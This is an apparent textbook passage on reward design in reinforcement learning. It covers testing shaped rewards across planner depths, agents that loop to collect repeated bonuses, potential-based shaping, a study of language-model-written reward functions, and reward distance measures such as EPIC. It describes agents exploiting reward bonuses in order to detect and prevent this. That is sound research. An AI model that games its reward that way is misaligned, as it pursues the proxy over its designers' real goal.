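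The test runs should begin from states that the search did not use. Jain and colleagues found that cost weights tuned on a few starting states could do worse from other states than the objective cost. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an error that a test can miss. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state. Some tests should therefore make the agent's preferred state unreachable.

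### Changing the planner's depth

The designer should also test the surrogate at other depths, since a faster or slower computer may later change how deep the agent can search.

A surrogate reward that works for one planner can fail for a shallower one. Suppose the surrogate adds a bonus of 0.2 for the fourth step right in the corridor. A planner with H = 4 values the bonus at 0.9³ × 0.2 = 0.146, which is more than the 0.1 on the left. A planner with H = 3 does not reach the bonus, so it goes left.

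A deeper planner can fail too. Suppose the agent may stand still, and the designer gives a planner with H = 1 the surrogate

r + 0.9V*(s′)

This planner acts optimally everywhere. On the last square before the goal, where V* is 1, it scores 1 for entering the goal and 0.9 for waiting, so it enters. The designer then gives the same surrogate to a planner with H = 2 and γ = 0.9:

| Plan on the last square | Score |
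|---|---|
| Enter the goal now | 1 |
| Wait, then enter the goal | 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 |

The planner waits, replans, gets the same scores and waits again, so it never enters the goal. Its objective return is zero, compared with 0.656 for the planner with H = 1. Deeper planners also wait forever. The surrogate already includes the value of the goal in V*(s′), and a deeper planner counts that value again on every step it waits.

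Subtracting V*(s) turns the surrogate into potential-based shaping and fixes the problem. Entering now scores 1 − 1 = 0, while waiting and then entering scores (0.9 − 1) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.1. At H = 1 the subtraction doesn't change which action scores highest, so a test at the original depth gives the same choice with either surrogate.

### Reward loops

An agent can also collect the same bonus repeatedly by moving in a loop. In Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), the agent rode a simulated bicycle in circles because it received a bonus for progress towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh recount the case in *ELLA* (2021).

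Suppose the bicycle is three steps from the goal, reaching the goal earns 1, each step closer earns a bonus of 0.5, and γ is 0.9. Riding straight to the goal earns 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 in bonuses and 0.81 for the goal, or about 2.17. A loop with two steps closer and two steps away earns 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 on the first lap. Each later lap is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656 times the one before it, so circling forever earns 0.95/(1 − 0.656) = 2.76, which is more than riding straight to the goal.

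Now replace the bonus with a potential of 0.5 at the start, 1 at two steps from the goal, 1.5 at one step and 0 at the goal. One lap then earns:

| Step | Bonus | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Closer | 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Closer | 0.9 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.35 | 0.315 |
| Away | 0.9 × 1 − 1.5 = −0.6 | −0.486 |
| Away | 0.9 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.55 | −0.401 |

The lap loses 0.172, and circling forever loses 0.5 in total. Riding straight to the goal earns 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31, which is 0.81 more than circling forever. This difference equals the goal's value without any bonus.

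This protects an agent that maximises its full return, but a planner with H = 1 could still circle the goal. If the potential one step from the goal is 1.5, the planner scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for entering and 0.9 × 1.5 − 1.5 = −0.15 for circling at the same distance. It enters only if that potential is below 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

Mirchandani and colleagues instead prevent loops by giving the agent a bonus for each useful subtask only once per episode. When the agent completes the whole task, the algorithm subtracts all the bonuses, adjusted for discounting. The agent keeps its bonuses in failed episodes, so they must be small enough that failure never yields more reward than success.

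### Rewards written by language models

Reward loops also appear when language models write the reward. Wang, Tang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reward functions for agents in small grid worlds, where a typical task was to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They found two common faults and a rarer one:

- **Flooding.** The function pays so much for ordinary steps that the goal hardly matters. One function paid 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time.

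- **Misreading the environment.** For example, the code mixes up the numbers that stand for different actions.

- **Weak bonuses.** The bonuses are too small to guide the agent.

To find these faults, they trained an agent on each function for 500 episodes and applied simple rules. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20 per cent suggested flooding. A reward below 0.1 with a success rate below 10 per cent suggested weak bonuses. The language model then received its old code, the results and any warnings, and rewrote the function. After up to three rounds, a new agent trained for 3,000 episodes. The table gives the average success rate over ten runs, in per cent:

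| Task | No added reward | First attempt | After refinement | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Refinement helped most on the tasks with keys and doors. On the last two tasks, the agent did best with no added reward.

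Much of the gain came from a list of common mistakes, which the model received during refinement but not on its first attempt. On KeyCorridor, the success rate was 11.5 per cent when the model received only the results of each trial, 70.7 per cent when it also received the list, and 86.7 per cent when it received the specific warnings as well. The difference between the last two rates was not statistically significant.

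In a stricter test, three language models received the list and a full description of the environment from the start. Refinement raised the average success rate in five of six comparisons, by up to 16 percentage points, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Haiku, writing two functions, keeping the better one and revising it twice worked about as well for the same number of model calls and training episodes. A designer should therefore start with a good description and the list, which take almost no resources.

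The rules also gave false alarms. The running and hopping robots had no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero however well they moved. The flooding warning appeared in every round, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward in response. Even on KeyCorridor, success rose from 71 to 100 per cent in a small test without the flooding rule. A high surrogate reward is a warning sign only if the designer has a meaningful objective score to compare it with, and even that score can be low early in training because the agent is still learning.

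### What reward distances miss

A designer may want to compare a learned reward with the objective reward without training an agent. The best-known measure for this is the EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues introduced. It first removes any potential-based shaping from each reward:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. To see why this removes shaping, let m be the average potential of a random state. Shaping changes the four terms by

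[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[γm − Φ(s′)] − [γm − Φ(s)] − γ[γm − m] = 0

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one instead of the other. The proof assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy, so it does not cover a planner with short lookahead. In the corridor, the sparse reward and the same reward with V* shaping have an EPIC distance of zero, but a planner with H = 1 earns 0.1 with the first and 0.656 with the second. Shaping with the distance potential sends that planner left, and the resulting reward is also at EPIC distance zero from both. EPIC can therefore check whether a learned reward expresses the right goal,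 but not whether a short-sighted agent can use it.

EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where the reward's values may be wrong. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) reduces this problem by taking the environment's dynamics into account. *STARC* (2023) proves that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. The measures it proposes bound the loss from above and below, according to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). These measures are still unaffected by shaping, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) treats as a requirement.

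Some training methods make the same assumption. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) train agents to do well under the worst reward in a set of plausible ones, and they merge rewards that differ only by shaping. This removes redundant cases for an agent that maximises its full return, but a short planner could behave quite differently under two rewards that were merged.

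### Measures that depend on the horizon

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* offers a measure that does detect this difference. For each depth H, it computes the gap

δ_H(s, a) = Q_H(s, π(s)) − Q_H(s, a)

where π is a policy that is optimal under the objective reward, and Q_H is the surrogate return over H steps from taking an action and then following π. A negative gap means that the wrong action a looks better than the right one at that depth.

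At the start of the corridor, the gap for going left under the sparse reward is −0.1 at depths 1 to 4 and 0.556 from depth 5 onwards. With V* shaping it is 0.556 at every depth, and the thesis proves that V* shaping always gives the full long-run gap. For the surrogate that made the deeper planner wait, the gap for waiting on the last square is 0.1 at H = 1 and −0.8 at H = 2, so the measure detects that fault too. To score a whole reward, the designer adds up how far the gaps fall short of their long-run values, over all states, wrong actions and chosen depths.

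*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) defines a reward's subjective discount as the lowest discount factor at which the reward still produces the desired policy, provided every value between it and the environment's own discount factor does too. In the corridor, the subjective discount is about 0.56 for the sparse reward and zero once the designer adds V* bonuses computed at γ = 0.9.

*Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead measures how much a reward would improve the agent's current policy, so the score changes as the agent learns.

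The gap measure needs an optimal policy, which a designer may not have. It also assumes that the agent follows this policy after its first action, whereas a planner's plan may contain different later actions. Neither the gap nor the subjective discount accounts for sampling errors or an optimiser that stops too early, so the designer still has to run the actual planner and record the objective reward it earns.
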